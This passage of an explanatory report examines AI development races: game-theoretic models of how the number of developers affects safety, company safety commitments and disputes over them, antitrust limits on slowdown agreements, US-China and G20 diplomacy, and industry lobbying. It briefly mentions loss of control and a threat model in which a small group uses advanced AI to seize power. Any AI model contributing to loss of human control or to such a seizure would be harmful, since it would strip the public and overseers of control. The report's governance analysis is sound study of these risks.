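| Nothing | 50%, 80% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
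| Its own capability | 67%, 83% | 33%, 67% | 1.3%, 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 67%, 83% | 42%, 67% | 10%, 22% |

More teams make things worse in most of these cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

In the version of the model where every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80 per cent risk. Extra teams matter only because they make a close second more likely. Concentration therefore matters more than the number of teams, and a field of twenty with one team far ahead is safer than two evenly matched rivals.

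These results depend on the strong assumptions that only the first AI matters, that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that the teams can't make agreements. The model also doesn't specify which teams to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but few of them could have challenged the leaders.

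### Later models and an experiment

In later models, the race runs over many rounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team can follow safety precautions or skip them and move faster, and the risk of disaster grows with the number of times the winner has skipped them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a reckless team endangers only its own project, so a large enough risk should deter it. For example, if five safe teams have equal chances of winning a prize, one of them that could guarantee a win by skipping precautions would gain from doing so unless its risk of disaster was above 80 per cent. With two teams, the threshold is 50 per cent.

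Even a high risk to themselves may not deter people from unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in two-player races often chose it even when that risk could reach 90 per cent. As in the other laboratory games, the stakes were far smaller than those a real developer faces.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled developers that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Each slows down only if an extra month reduces the total hazard by more than

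N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π the prize's share of what is at stake. The first term grows because each developer counts only 1/N of the hazard it creates, and the second because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's main numbers, the hurdle is 5 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four.

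| | Length of the most dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common speed limit | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent figure is assumed from a scenario, and Gan set the prize's influence so that three developers would race at the assumed speed, so the comparisons are more informative than the risk levels. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while binding all three to the same speed limit lowers it by 69. If only one developer slows to that limit, its rivals also slow somewhat, but the risk is still 57 per cent.

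Gan also found that sharing discoveries could help, because no developer could get ahead if all of them published immediately. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but they were considering information about rivals' progress, which gives a developer a reason to hurry when a rival is close behind. Gan accepts that in practice publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

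### What the leading companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop good safety practices and share research. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Most of what they exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the sharing has made.

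The commitments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more followed. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The testing organisation METR found that twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025.

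The published frameworks were not very demanding. That month, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded eight developers on safety more broadly. The best received a C+, and none scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control.

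There have also been disputes over whether companies kept their commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google denied the accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. By then California law required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the alleged breach would also have broken the law.

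Some companies have made their promises depend on what their rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. The race models would predict this. Conditional promises could also sustain restraint if companies could see that their rivals were keeping theirs, but a framework that lets a company follow the least careful developer doesn't require the others to stay careful.

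Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Twenty-six companies signed at the start, many of them small. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaking the Act's rules until August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement yet.

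The latest promise came on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding".

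| Promise | Companies | Absent at the start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 by 2024 | xAI, Chinese developers | None |
| Seoul commitments | 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | None |
| EU code of practice | 26, and xAI in part | Meta, leading Chinese developers | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers | None |

The accord is the clearest test so far of what small numbers can achieve among AI companies. Its signatories include all five American developers in Epoch AI's compute estimates, so the president could meet every key American actor at once. The accord was voluntary and set no limit on how fast they could develop AI. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety effort fivefold lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the developers cancel part of the gain by racing faster. Having few parties seems to have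 made it easy to reach an agreement, but not a demanding one.

### How competition law limits agreements

An agreement between AI companies on the speed of development could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some deals between rivals, such as fixing prices, without weighing their benefits, and judge others by a "rule of reason" that considers their overall effect on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

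In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Amodei thought that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

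On 18 September, four consumers sued. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that their complaint relies almost entirely on these public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) says the alleged harm fell on paying subscribers. The plaintiffs are seeking triple damages, so even a weak case could make companies cautious about talking to one another.

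The companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted that companies seeking exemptions were sincere in asking for safety rules (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

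Some lawyers think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, such as a Justice Department letter on whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and that the European carmakers that held back cleaner diesel technology might have tried to do the same.

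Barrett's limit on the size of agreements doesn't apply to firms that can enforce a contract in court, but rivals can't enforce an illegal contract. They can lawfully lobby together for a law setting a speed limit, which would also bind a developer that refused to sign an agreement.

### Two leading states

Most of the leading AI developers are in China and the United States, so an agreement between the two countries would cover much of the frontier. Both signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Their officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to this, since neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine, and the agreement didn't restrict how either developed AI.

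The United States and China have only one relationship to settle, but they lack some of the conditions that helped the United States and the Soviet Union. The Cold War rivals agreed on strategic limits after reaching rough parity. China owns only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, so a freeze on compute would preserve the American lead. A limit on capabilities would look fairer, because Chinese models are only months behind, but inspectors can't measure capabilities by satellite. Either government could also train a model in secret and hide a copy much more easily than a missile silo. *The Tragedy of Productivity* makes the qualitative but plausible judgement that AI is less favourable for cooperation than successful arms-control cases on most of eight dimensions.

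The American and Chinese governments also have to control their own companies. A Soviet leader could order a missile factory to stop, whereas a Chinese or American company can publish a model that developers in any third country can modify. The two governments could therefore slow the most expensive training runs without limiting what everyone else does with models already released.

Britain has proposed working through a larger group, the G20. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, South Korea and Japan, and the European Union represents the Netherlands. Taiwan,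 where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't a member.

The G20 works by consensus, so the compact can only be as strong as the most reluctant member will accept. It could still be useful if it led to incident reports that governments could compare. A deal between the United States and China alone would leave out most of the people affected. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven main international AI initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none.

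### Lobbying and election money

Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic had said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. A weaker law requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support.

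Industry pressure also seems to have weakened a federal measure. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models. Trump delayed signing after industry figures, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, objected, and the June version allowed 30 days. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls the June order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market to date, although companies don't have to take part.

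Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. More recent spending has gone to elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Meta also set up its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

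These sums are small compared with what the companies have at stake. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a rule would reduce that valuation by 1 per cent, or $14 billion, a $125 million campaign would pay for itself by lowering the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. One company could profitably pay for the whole campaign, as a single company could in the earlier industries that blocked rules.

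The split among AI companies resembles the one among cigarette makers in 2009, when Philip Morris backed regulation and its rivals suspected it of protecting its lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Slowing down might preserve Anthropic's lead, but it would also reduce its sales. A sincere company would make the same request, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from the request alone.

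### Whether few developers are desirable

The main argument for having few developers is that they are easier to oversee. In May 2026, CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki 2026). It had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, so five agreements covered four of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates. With 500 developers, CAISI would need far more staff and would probably miss some. A large company also has more to lose from a scandal and more money to pay for the harm it causes. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the pressure to skimp on safety.

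Opponents argue that keeping the number of developers small replaces one danger with another. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues warned that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need many soldiers and officials to cooperate. That group might be a company with the only leading model, or a government that controlled the company. Having fewer developers also gives each one more influence over its regulator, which may depend on it for expertise. Rules written around a few large companies can then keep out newcomers even if the rules do little for safety. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all.

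Others think the present number is about right. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, said in March 2026 that the country was "blessed" to have at least five frontier developers that kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). That competition lowers prices and keeps any one company from dominating. But in the race models, developers this evenly matched have the strongest reason to neglect safety.

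How many developers someone prefers depends partly on which harm they fear most. Someone worried about accidents in a race will want few, while someone worried about a seizure of power will want several that can check one another. Both have reason to want outsiders to see what the developers are doing, since having few developers makes oversight easier but doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out. The White House accord requires outside audits but doesn't require the companies to publish the results.
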